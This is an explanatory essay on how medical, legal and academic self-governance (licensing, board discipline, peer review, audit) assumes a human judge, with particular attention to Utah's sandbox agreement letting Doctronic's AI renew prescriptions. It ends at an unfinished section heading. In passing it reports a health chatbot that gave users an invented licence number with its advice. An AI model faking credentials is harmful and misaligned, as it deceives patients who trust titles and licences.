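# Which professional self-governance institutions assume that judgment is human

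## What do self-governing professions assume about who makes a judgment?

A profession governs itself when its own members decide who may enter it, what counts as good work and whom to discipline, under authority that the state or long custom has given them. Medicine and law are the standard cases, and university scholarship follows the pattern more loosely. Licensing, the best-known instrument of self-governance, extends well beyond these fields. About one in four jobs in the United States requires an occupational licence, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025).

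States delegate this authority because clients cannot judge the quality of expert work, and elected officials are hardly better able to. A patient who recovers does not know whether the treatment helped, and a defendant who loses does not know whether a better lawyer would have won. Weiss and Richman's *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* describes this arrangement as a kind of social contract in which professionals invest in valuable knowledge and the state in return defers to them on standards and discipline. In American medicine, the authority has passed from the federal government to the states, then to physician-led licensing boards, and then to each hospital's medical staff.

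Some critics doubt that professional self-governance serves the public well. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, argues in the Marketplace interview that boards adapt slowly to technology and so keep useful services from people. *AI Accelerates Operational Intelligence, Not Wisdom*, an article on the New York State Bar Association's website, accuses lawyers of having used "delay to protect turf rather than to protect judgment." A profession that resists AI may be protecting its patients or its income, and its public arguments will probably sound the same in both cases.

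AI systems now do part of the judging in several professions. The institutions described here are in the United States and the United Kingdom because most of the evidence on the consequences comes from those two countries in 2025 and 2026.

### Six institutions

A state licenses people to practise medicine or law once they have finished a set training and passed examinations, and forbids anyone else to practise. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors.

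A US state medical board investigates complaints about licensed doctors, hears the doctor's account, and can order retraining, restrict a practice or revoke the licence. Bar discipline does the same for lawyers. In the US it usually operates under the authority of a state's highest court, and in England and Wales it operates through bodies such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Its sanctions range from a reprimand to the loss of the right to practise.

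Peer review refers to two practices. In scholarship, a journal editor sends a manuscript to researchers in its field, who advise on whether to publish it. In US hospitals, a committee of physicians reviews a colleague's conduct against usual practice after a patient has come to harm, and may recommend that the hospital withdraw the colleague's right to work there. A hospital must run such a process to receive money from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

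Tenure protects an academic from dismissal except for serious cause or in an institutional emergency. US universities typically decide whether to grant it after about six years, once colleagues and outside scholars have judged the candidate's record. British universities stopped granting it to new staff after legislation in 1988. Clinical audit, a routine practice particularly in the UK's National Health Service, compares the care patients received with a written standard. Clinicians then change what fell short and measure again.

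### Six assumptions, and a test for finding them

All six institutions developed when only a human expert could make an expert judgment, so nobody had to write down that a doctor is a person. That unwritten premise contains six more specific assumptions. The names below were coined for this analysis and do not come from any statute or professional code.

- The person assumption: the one who judges is a human being who can hold a credential and answer questions.
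- The carry-over assumption: competence shown in an examination or a track record extends to new cases and lasts.
- The signature assumption: whoever signs a decision is the one who formed the judgment.
- The correction assumption: punishment or teaching can reach whoever erred, and that person judges better afterwards.
- The independence assumption: two professionals judge separately, so their errors differ and one can catch the other's.
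- The effort assumption: a judgment costs its maker time, which limits how many anyone can produce.

To identify institutions that assume judgment is human, one can list the steps of each institution, replace the person with an automated system, and check whether each step still serves its purpose. Some steps will become impossible, as when a board has nobody to suspend. Others will continue as before, but it will no longer be safe to draw the same conclusions from them, which is harder to notice. The test doesn't measure how well the system judges, since a system that outperforms the doctor it replaced may still leave the board with nobody to question.

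### One prescription, followed twice

A doctor renews a patient's prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in people with weak kidneys. The state tested her years ago, before she treated patients on her own. She checks the patient's last blood pressure reading and blood test, asks about dizziness, and signs. A pharmacist then checks the prescription against the patient's other medicines. The doctor's part takes a few minutes, which limits how many renewals she can do in a day.

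Suppose she overlooks a test showing that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated, and the patient is hospitalized with an abnormal heart rhythm. If the patient complains, the board can write to her, because her name is on the prescription, and ask what she looked at and why she went ahead. It may treat the error as an isolated lapse, require her to take a course, or suspend her if it finds a pattern. If a hospital committee takes up the case, she and her colleagues reconstruct what happened. An audit of the clinic's renewals would show whether her colleagues also sign without a recent blood test. She will probably check kidney results for the rest of her career.

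Now the clinic hands prescription renewals to an autonomous clinical AI, which makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. A pilot in Utah has already done this. The patient, the drug and the overlooked test are the same as before.

Software can sit a written examination and may well pass it, but the examination only samples what a candidate can do. For a human candidate, the state infers from that sample, and from years of supervised practice, that the person will cope with cases the examination didn't cover and will still cope next year. Both inferences are shaky for software. A model can answer examination questions well yet misread a record laid out in an unfamiliar way, and the vendor may swap in a different model next month under the same product name.

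When an AI system forms the judgment behind a prescription, perhaps nobody signs it, or perhaps the clinic's medical director signs without having seen the case. If the director signs, the prescription looks the same to the pharmacist as before, but the name on it is no longer that of whoever formed the judgment. This is delegation, meaning that an AI system forms all or part of a judgment for which a professional or an organisation answers.

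The board can write to the director, who can truthfully reply that she did not make the decision. It cannot suspend the software, because the software holds no licence. Civil courts face a similar difficulty. In New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026), Mary Young of the law firm Kingsley Napley explains that English law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, so a claimant has to pursue the companies that develop, operate or deploy them.

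A reprimand can teach a doctor not to repeat a mistake, but it does nothing to a model. Engineers can change the model, though, and their fix can reach every copy at once, whereas what the doctor learns stays mostly with her. Correction may therefore work better than before if the engineers hear about the error, but the ordinary process for complaints against doctors has no step for telling them.

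The pharmacy's check and the complaints process also weaken, though nobody decides to remove them. If the pharmacy's checking software runs on the same underlying model as the prescribing software, both may miss the same blood test. And because the system can renew thousands of prescriptions in the time the doctor needs for a handful, it may repeat the error for every patient with a similar record before the first complaint arrives. Audit weakens least, since anyone can count renewals issued without a recent blood test, whether a person or software approved them.

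Weiss and Richman reach a similar conclusion about hospital peer review. They write that the process depends on the physician under review having insight into their own conduct, recalling events accurately, cooperating, and communicating clearly within a trusted circle. They compare AI with "an uncooperative physician" whose logic colleagues cannot follow. They also note that a committee examines perhaps a few dozen bad outcomes a month, while a hospital's medication-order software checks thousands of entries a day.

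Human reviewers have often not been independent either, so the software should not be compared with an ideal committee. Weiss and Richman also report that reviewers, who are unpaid, must judge classmates, friends and the doctors who send them patients, so they let some poor practice go. Others have used review to drive out a competitor. In one such case, Dr Timothy Patrick sued physicians of the Astoria Clinic and won $2.2 million, and Congress later gave legal immunity to reviewers who act in good faith. With AI, the institution can no longer assume independence even when everyone behaves well.

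### What a professional judgment is

How much it matters who makes a judgment depends on what professional judgment involves. The law professor Frank Pasquale argues in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019) that it is more than mapping inputs, such as symptoms and test results, to an output, such as a drug. He says two errors underlie projects to replace professionals. Reductionism breaks a profession into jobs, jobs into tasks, and tasks into observation, information processing and action. Functionalism treats the profession as a means to a fixed end, such as keeping people fit for work, so anything that achieves the end can replace the professional. On his account, good practitioners weigh facts together with values, and one patient's needs together with society's claims.

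Pasquale's most persuasive example is a patient with advanced heart failure who can choose open-heart surgery, with a 10 percent chance of eleven more months, or face likely death within three months without it. No calculation can settle that choice. Pasquale asks whether the answer would become obvious if the surgery offered a 5 percent chance of nine months, or a 2 percent chance of five. He would refuse the surgery at that point, but he accepts that other patients would not.

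Pasquale argues for keeping doctors involved even in care as routine as a blood-pressure renewal. Nobody can tell in advance which visits will depend on a patient's values, so a clinic that takes doctors out of routine visits also loses the chance for them to notice when those values matter. A patient may mention at a renewal that the tablets leave her too dizzy to look after her grandchildren, which raises the question of what the treatment is for. The argument is partly empirical, and its strength depends on how often doctors notice such things at renewals, many of which involve no conversation. Pasquale adds that any plausible substitute would be far inferior to a skilled practitioner. That judgment was about the technology of 2019 and carries little weight now, but the argument about values does not depend on it.

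On the functional view, only measurable results count. Richard Susskind, then technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, argues for this view in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (2018). He told an audience of two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. When a new method reliably delivers the same outcome more cheaply or conveniently, he expects clients to switch, and he sides with them. He thinks professionals who list the tasks a machine cannot do are asking the wrong question. A robot cannot plead before a judge, for example, but a court that takes evidence and arguments online does not need oral pleading. Similarly, if there were an affordable vaccine against all cancers, he doubts that anyone would restrict it to keep oncologists in work.

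Susskind concedes three limits. Some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, although he struggles to find an example. A new method has to be sustainable, which may mean keeping some of the existing staff and processes to support it. And clients may not want what they need. He calls all three limits peripheral, but the third is hard to treat as peripheral because the client's inability to judge is the reason states allowed professions to govern themselves.

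Susskind's defenders reply that a regulator could measure outcomes on the client's behalf. The disagreement then depends on whether people agree on the right outcome and whether anyone can measure it. Pasquale points out that surgeons rated on thirty-day patient survival may avoid the very sick. The functional view is well supported for lisinopril, since pressure readings and hospital admissions are easy to count. In the heart-failure case there is no agreed result to count. Someone who holds the functional view will also accept a board having nobody to question, so long as patients do no worse.

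### Advice as a relationship with duties

In *Artificial Professional Advice*, Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, begins her analysis with the relationship between a professional and the person receiving advice. Haupt describes a patient who has to trust the doctor because only the doctor has the knowledge the patient needs. Even with access to information, such as a website that lists the causes of dizziness, the patient still needs someone to say which cause applies to her.

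The law attaches duties to that position. The doctor must give accurate and complete advice by the current standards of the profession, fit it to the patient, and put the patient's interests first. If the advice falls below the standard and does harm, the doctor is liable. Licensing applies before the relationship starts, and malpractice law applies when it goes wrong. During the relationship, the doctor has fiduciary duties, the obligations of care and loyalty that the law places on people whom others must trust. Haupt writes that this framework traditionally "assumed interactions between human actors", which is close to the person assumption.

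*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) concludes that regulators of AI advice should start from professional duties and consider the technology later, because the patient's interest in good advice is the same whoever or whatever gives it. Haupt argues that existing licensing rules can extend to AI because a licence is meant to ensure competence, and proposals to license AI systems directly build on that idea. Existing disciplinary rules fit AI badly. The threat of a sanction may bring a doctor back to the professional standard, but a machine-learning system is unlikely to respond to one, and punishing its programmers makes less sense the more its behaviour comes from training. Haupt would put the obligation on the professional who uses the system, who must be competent to use it. In her view, a licensed doctor who does not understand the technology is not a qualified supervisor.

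This works while a professional is present. Haupt stipulated in 2019 that AI would not entirely replace doctors "for now", and she recognised that the licensing question becomes pressing once a system advises without supervision. Many people already take advice from unsupervised systems. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes Nita Farahany of Duke University as saying, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Patients may not see the difference. ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* reports on a chatbot that gave users an invented licence number along with its medical advice. Gretchen Chapman, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, explains there that people rarely check what experts tell them and rely on credentials and titles, so a false licence number can win their trust.

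In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) would place the missing duties on whoever deploys the system, within the scope of what the system took on, and would not let companies disclaim them in their terms of service. Marks thinks courts can do this under existing doctrine, without a new statute. The patient would then be owed loyalty again, but by a company where nobody considered her case.

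American constitutional law has moved against part of Haupt's framework. She holds that ordinary free-speech rules cannot apply to professional advice, because its value lies in its content and the state must be able to act against bad advice. On 31 March 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Colorado counselor's challenge to a ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) summarises the holding: a law that regulates talk therapy according to the counselor's viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling could undermine states' authority over medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling*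 (2026). A column from the same outlet, *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, describes the decision as drastically cutting the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say. The majority described its ruling as limited to treatment that consists only of speech. That excludes a lisinopril prescription, but the maker of a chatbot that only talks could argue that the ruling covers its product.

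## Who can hold a professional licence?

In practice, only a human being can hold a licence to practise medicine, law or engineering in the United States. Most of the statutes imply this by describing an applicant who went to school, has a character and can commit a crime, and by mentioning no other kind. Since 2025, a few state legislatures have begun to state the requirement explicitly.

Each state has its own rules. New York's for medicine are typical enough to follow through.

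### The steps to a licence

New York's Education Law defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease", among other conditions. The definition covers these acts regardless of who or what performs them, so software that tells a patient she has shingles fits its plain wording. The rule that the practitioner must be human comes from the next provision, which allows "only a person licensed or otherwise authorized" to practise, and from the list of requirements for applicants.

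The applicant needs a degree from a medical school that the state recognises. No state could check everything a doctor has learned, so it relies on the school to take every student through roughly the same subjects and hospital wards. This is the carry-over assumption, and the examination that follows depends on it too. Nobody accredits the training of a language model in this way, and even its developer may struggle to say what the training covered.

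New York also requires the applicant to be at least twenty-one and "of good moral character". Medical boards ask about convictions and past discipline, and bar examiners also look into honesty and debts. These checks assume that the applicant has a past and will remain the same person. The correction assumption applies here too, since an applicant with an old conviction can try to show that he has changed. A model has no personal history, but it may have a record from earlier use. If the same version runs everywhere, that record is probably better evidence of future conduct than a graduate's lack of convictions, but the application form has no place for it.

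The next step is supervised practice, which for doctors is usually a hospital residency. Senior doctors watch juniors treat patients and give them more freedom as they improve. This assumes that juniors learn from correction and that they work slowly enough for someone to follow (the effort assumption). This would be the easiest step to adapt to software, because a clinic can check a system's decisions for a while before letting it act alone. Proposals to license AI borrow from it.

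Professional licensing assumes that the licence holder is a person. The state issues the licence to a named individual whom it can find and question. If software could hold one, the state would have to decide whether the holder was the underlying model, one version of it, the product or the company. Continuing education requirements also assume a human holder. California, for example, requires its doctors to complete 50 hours every two years, on the view that a competent doctor stays broadly competent but needs to refresh their knowledge. A vendor may replace a model at any time, so the state would need to retest it rather than count hours.

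The last two steps, a protected title and a ban on unlicensed practice, protect the public from people who skipped the earlier ones. A title such as "registered nurse" lets a patient infer that the person using it met all the earlier requirements, and the ban makes that inference safer. In New York, unlicensed practice is a felony, and the law applies to anyone who practises without authority or "holds himself out" as able to. Both steps assume a wrongdoer whom a prosecutor can charge.

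### How much the word "person" excludes

American statutes often use "person" to include companies, so the word alone doesn't prove that a licence holder must be human. California's medical practice act is more explicit: "Only natural persons shall be licensed". A related section denies professional rights to "corporations and other artificial legal entities". Its drafters were worried about businesses controlling doctors, long before AI was a concern, but the requirement that licence holders be natural persons also excludes software.

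California's ban on the unauthorised practice of law begins "No person shall practice law" and makes an exception for licensees of the State Bar. Software is not a legal person, but the company that sells it is, and in 1999 a federal court in Texas used that state's ban to stop sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped users fill in wills and contracts. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban on sales. The exemption depends on this disclaimer, regardless of how much judgment the product exercises. Quicken Family Lawyer asked fixed questions and completed forms. A chatbot that interprets a tenant's own lease does much more of what a lawyer does, but its maker could claim the same exemption by adding the disclaimer.

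Most state medical and pharmacy laws presume a licensed human prescriber, according to the law firm Quarles in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Once Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, pharmacists in other states had to consider whether those renewals were valid there. Quarles leaves open whether existing definitions of "prescriber" and "practitioner" exclude AI when they don't mention it. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI systems to prescribe approved drugs, but only where state law authorises it, so the answer would still depend on those state definitions.

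### Responsible charge in engineering

Engineering has the licensing rule best suited to delegated work, because engineers have long signed for work they did not do alone. A professional engineer puts a personal seal on the plans for a bridge, even if junior staff drew them and software calculated the loads. State laws allow this if the engineer is in "responsible charge", which California's code defines as independent control and direction of the work through "initiative, skill, and independent judgment".

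California's engineering board also requires an engineer who signs to be "capable of answering questions asked by equally qualified engineers" about the decisions in the project. The questions are meant to establish that the engineer made those decisions and knew enough to make them. Few other professional rules state the signature assumption so directly. The rule allows any amount of help, from people or machines, as long as a human can account for the choices.

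The test would catch an engineer who seals an AI-generated design without understanding it, but only if someone asks the questions. Boards seldom ask them before something goes wrong. A well-prepared engineer might also study the design afterwards and answer every question about decisions the software had made.

### Legislators write the requirement down

Oregon offers the clearest case of an implied rule becoming explicit. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses there grew anxious after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program for work that nurses did at ten times that rate. Travis Nelson, a state representative and a nurse, proposed barring AI systems from using the title of nurse. He wrote in a one-page summary, *Nurse Title Protections*, that Oregon protected the title "for individuals but not for technology". A legislative analyst, Nieubuurt (2025), similarly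 wrote in *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* that "a person must be licensed or certified" to practise nursing in Oregon.

Oregon's *House Bill 2748* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using eight titles, among them registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant. The first version covered the title "nurse" on its own, but the final version does not. A company might therefore argue that the new section leaves it free to market an "AI nurse", although older Oregon rules on the title could still prevent this.

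The Oregon law also does not restrict the tasks themselves, so the $9-an-hour program may do exactly the same work under another name. That makes sense if the main danger is that patients misunderstand who is caring for them, which legislators did discuss. It does much less to protect patients from bad care or to help nurses worried about their jobs. California took a similar approach in 2025 with a law that bars AI products from using terms that imply a health care licence.

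Illinois went further with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed individual conducts it. The Act defines a licensed professional as "an individual who holds a valid license", which leaves little doubt that the holder is human. Companies as well as individuals face penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, so the state can act even when no therapist is involved.

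Licensed therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and prepare records, including therapy notes, but they keep full responsibility. If a therapist records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive a written explanation and give specific consent, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

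The Act's definition of licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how the limits on AI apply to psychiatrists. The Act also exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". Many people discuss their distress with general-purpose chatbots that are not advertised as therapists. These conversations may well be attempts to "improve an individual's mental health", which the Act counts as therapy, but the chatbots' makers can reply that they never purported to offer any. The Act clearly covers products sold as AI therapists, but it probably does little about the general-purpose chatbots that more people use.

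The Illinois Act restricts who may conduct therapy rather than which views a therapist may express, so the strict test the US Supreme Court applied in *Chiles v. Salazar* would not automatically apply to it.

By August 2025, at least 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed some law on AI in health care, according to a count by the consultancy Avalere Health cited in Martin's *Licensure and Regulatory Implications in the Face of the AI Revolution*. Many of these laws deal with insurers' decisions on claims or with disclosure, and most do not reserve a licence or title for humans.

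Doctors' organisations want the law to require that licence holders be human. A resolution put to a section of the American Medical Association in March 2026 sought model legislation to keep the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing boards, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June the association's delegates voted to lobby for laws under which AI tools would work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report. The delegates also asked for a study of how to regulate and license autonomous AI. By November they had decided that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, a policy the AMA announced under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

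The association does not license anyone, so its policy binds only its own lobbying. Its members have an obvious financial interest in the outcome. The policy still matters because legislators listen to doctors, and because an implied rule gives a state agency more room to interpret it than an explicit one. In Utah, an executive agency gave permission for AI renewals.

The association's case depends partly on what counts as practising medicine. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the association's chief executive doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts. If diagnosis is only a component of medicine, then software that diagnoses well is not yet a doctor. But a company could use the same argument against doctors, claiming that software which only diagnoses is not practising medicine and needs no licence. New York's definition avoids this problem because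 it lists diagnosing as practice in its own right.

### What an examination shows about a person and about a model

Passing a licensing examination is good evidence about a medical graduate mainly because of what examiners already know about graduates. A candidate who answers a question on kidney function correctly probably learned the related material in the same course. She has also spent months on wards, hearing patients describe symptoms badly and working out what they meant. The examination doesn't measure most of this and relies on the fact that measured and unmeasured skills tend to go together among people who took the same route.

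American examiners openly rely on the assumption that judgment is human. Until 2020, the national medical licensing examination included a day of consultations with actors playing patients. The examiners suspended that part during the pandemic and abolished it in 2021, leaving schools and residencies to judge how graduates deal with patients.

A model may have read more medicine than any doctor, including questions much like those in the examination, without ever having taken a history from a confused patient. Its high marks are therefore weaker evidence of its other skills than a graduate's would be. In one respect the model is easier to examine, because a result for one version applies to every copy of it, whereas each graduate needs a separate examination.

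*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from the University of Oxford and published in February 2026, provides the best direct evidence on this. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves as the patient. About three-quarters consulted one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

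Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse than the people using the models at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

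In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of cases, well below their scores when tested alone. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them supplied more later. Only about a third of the models' suggestions were right, and users chose among them little better than chance. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

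Bean and colleagues also tested whether an examination would have predicted these results. They gave the models questions in the style of licensing examinations on the same topics and compared the scores with real users' results for each model and scenario. The examination scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with users' results. Simulated participants, played by another model, did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to the real results. Thirty comparisons are too few to rule out a modest correlation between examination scores and users' results, but a licensing board would want a strong one.

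The participants were healthy people reading from a script, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or less fully. All three models also date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on comparisons in which newer systems beat physicians. Google's research system AMIE did better in simulated examinations, and OpenAI's o3 did better at diagnosing complex cases. These tests went well beyond multiple-choice questions, and the results make it hard to argue that models lack medical knowledge. None of the comparisons measured what members of the public do with a chatbot's answer at home.

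*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) addresses that gap. It argues that test cases arrive already in clinical form, with the relevant facts picked out, whereas real patients give vague or misleading accounts and may play down a serious symptom. It proposes testing whether the model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan, judges urgency under uncertainty and leaves notes that a clinician could use, all of which junior doctors learn to do on the wards. Test design can also understate a model's ability. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (March 2026) attributes measured triage failure partly to the format of the test, so a model that does badly in one kind of test may do better in another.

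### Human examinations also predict imperfectly

A defender of AI can fairly reply that nobody holds human examinations to this standard, though they do predict some outcomes. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied heart patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. They found that a 20-point increase in a doctor's score, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a relative reduction of about 4% in deaths. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's clinical skills examination and found that those with low scores for communicating with patients later drew more complaints to regulators.

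Those effects are real but small. A state that licensed doctors on examination marks alone would admit many poor ones, so states also require accredited schools and years of supervised work. Software that has only passed the examination has met one of several requirements, and the fair comparison is with a graduate who has never seen a patient. The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who would reject AI because its examination results are imperfect evidence, but it does not justify accepting those results on their own.

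Bean and colleagues recommend testing systems with real and varied users before public release, which would supply some of the missing evidence. But such studies are slow: the journal received their paper in May 2025 and published it nine months later, about two years after the release of the models it tested. The medical licensing timetable depends on graduates still being much the same doctors two years after they pass.

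## What can a medical board do about software that treats patients?

Software has no licence that a medical board could revoke, so the board can act only against the people and companies involved with it. In October 2025 Utah agreed not to use even those powers against one company, Doctronic, while its AI system renews prescriptions on set terms. The state has published the agreement and much of the dispute that followed.

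### From complaint to sanction

Most disciplinary cases start with a complaint from a patient or relative, although hospitals, insurers and other doctors also report concerns. The board's staff first check that the complaint is about someone they regulate and describes conduct that would break the state's medical practice act, the law that defines medicine and lists the grounds for discipline. They close many complaints at this point. The acts differ from state to state, but the Federation of State Medical Boards publishes a template, *A Guide to the Essentials of a Modern Medical Practice Act*, and urges its member boards to consider adopting any part of it.

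If a complaint goes forward, an investigator asks the doctor for her account and gets the patient's records. A physician in the same field usually reads the file and advises whether a competent colleague would have acted as she did. The doctor can bring a lawyer and answer the allegations, because American courts treat a licence as a kind of property that a state may not take away without a fair procedure. In many cases the doctor settles and accepts a sanction. If she contests the charges, she gets a hearing and can appeal to a court if she loses.

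A reprimand is among the mildest sanctions. A board can also fine a doctor, require her to take a course, have a colleague check her records while she is on probation, forbid her to prescribe certain drugs, suspend her or revoke her licence. Boards report serious sanctions to a national databank that hospitals and other states' boards consult, so a sanctioned doctor cannot easily start again elsewhere.

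Not every board holds these powers itself. In Utah, the Division of Professional Licensing, part of the state's Department of Commerce, makes the decisions and the medical board advises it.

### When no licensee made the decision

In the lisinopril example, the software held no licence and the clinic's medical director had not seen the case. A reviewing physician could still read the record and conclude that a competent doctor would have checked the patient's kidney function, so the board can establish that the care was poor. It then has to find someone that conclusion applies to.

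How serious this is depends on what the software does. BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a presentation from the body that certifies athletic trainers, sorts AI tools into three groups. Administrative tools schedule appointments and transcribe notes. Decision-support tools make proposals that a professional accepts or rejects, so "a credentialed human stays in the loop, and on the hook". Existing discipline covers both groups. The presentation treats the boards' powers over autonomous tools, which act on their own, as an open question.

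A board has two indirect ways to act against an autonomous tool. It can discipline a doctor for poor supervision, if a doctor had agreed to supervise the tool. Or the state can pursue the company for practising medicine without a licence, which is plausible wherever the law defines practice by the act performed, as New York's does. A charge of unlicensed practice applies whether the software treats patients well or badly. It can shut a service down, but it offers no equivalent of probation or a restriction on certain drugs, so a regulator who thinks the software is useful but should check kidney results has no suitable ordinary sanction.

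In slides on a work group that would advise the medical board, Utah officials note that there is no regulatory category for systems that "behave like supervised/semi-autonomous health practitioners", no standard way to report near misses, and no clear boundary between a pilot, a deployment and an experiment.

### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. The Office can temporarily waive particular rules so that a company can test an AI product under monitoring, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), companies in any industry may apply with a plan for deployment and safety, and the Office consults specialists in the field before it approves a health product.

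Doctronic runs a free chatbot that answers health questions and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Utah announced its agreement with the company on 6 January 2026, calling it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The agreement runs for twelve months, and the company may ask for one extension of up to a year. The Office, the Division and Doctronic are parties to it, but the medical board is not.

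A patient who wants to renew a prescription opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks the label against the records of Surescripts, a national electronic prescription network. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects or new illnesses. If her answers fit its guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to her pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI system. It passes complicated cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

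The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. It may renew about 190 drugs (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* counts 192), including vitamins, antihistamines, blood thinners and lisinopril.

The agreement has three phases, which differ in when a physician looks at the case:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
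|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one the software works as decision support, because a physician approves each renewal. In phase two the patient may already be taking the drug when a physician first reads her case. Only phase three would make the system a fully autonomous clinical AI.

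### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The Division promised Doctronic that it will take no action over unlicensed practice when the system renews prescriptions within the agreement. Without this promise, the company would risk a charge of unlicensed practice for every renewal issued without a physician's decision.

The Division will also take no action for unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a provider who is "solely" the named prescriber on a renewal and does not deal directly with the patient. The prescription still carries a name, which Drug Topics (2026) reports is that of a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist therefore sees a doctor's name as usual, but the signature assumption no longer holds, because the state has agreed in writing beforehand that this doctor will not answer to the Division for the decision.

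There is a reasonable argument for this, since disciplining a doctor for a judgment she never made would be unfair. But it means the Division can discipline neither the company nor the doctor for a bad renewal if the company kept to the terms. The outcome is less clear for a physician who carelessly approves a renewal in phase one. The promise probably doesn't cover her, because she has done more than lend her name, though her lawyer could point out that she relied on the technology, as the clause requires.

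The agreement replaces discipline with a contract between the state and the company. Before each renewal, the system must tell the patient that she is dealing with AI and that she can complain to the Office, which is separate from the medical board. Each month the company reports how many renewals the system accepted and refused and how often physicians agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The company promised to log every decision point, so an investigator should have a better record than most doctors could give of a renewal they approved in a few minutes.

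The contract also gives the state more ways to respond than a charge of unlicensed practice. The Office can demand a plan to fix a problem, tighten the safeguards, or end the contract at any time for any reason. If the contract lapses, the Division regains its ordinary powers. Tightening a safeguard is a kind of correction, but the officials who run the contract now decide on it, and the medical profession can only advise them.

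Patients keep their right to sue. But for the first months, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals because, in its view, the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. A court might have refused to enforce the terms. Even so, the state had waived discipline while the company's terms stated that patients could recover little, and the Office raised this four months after the launch.

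### The case for the pilot

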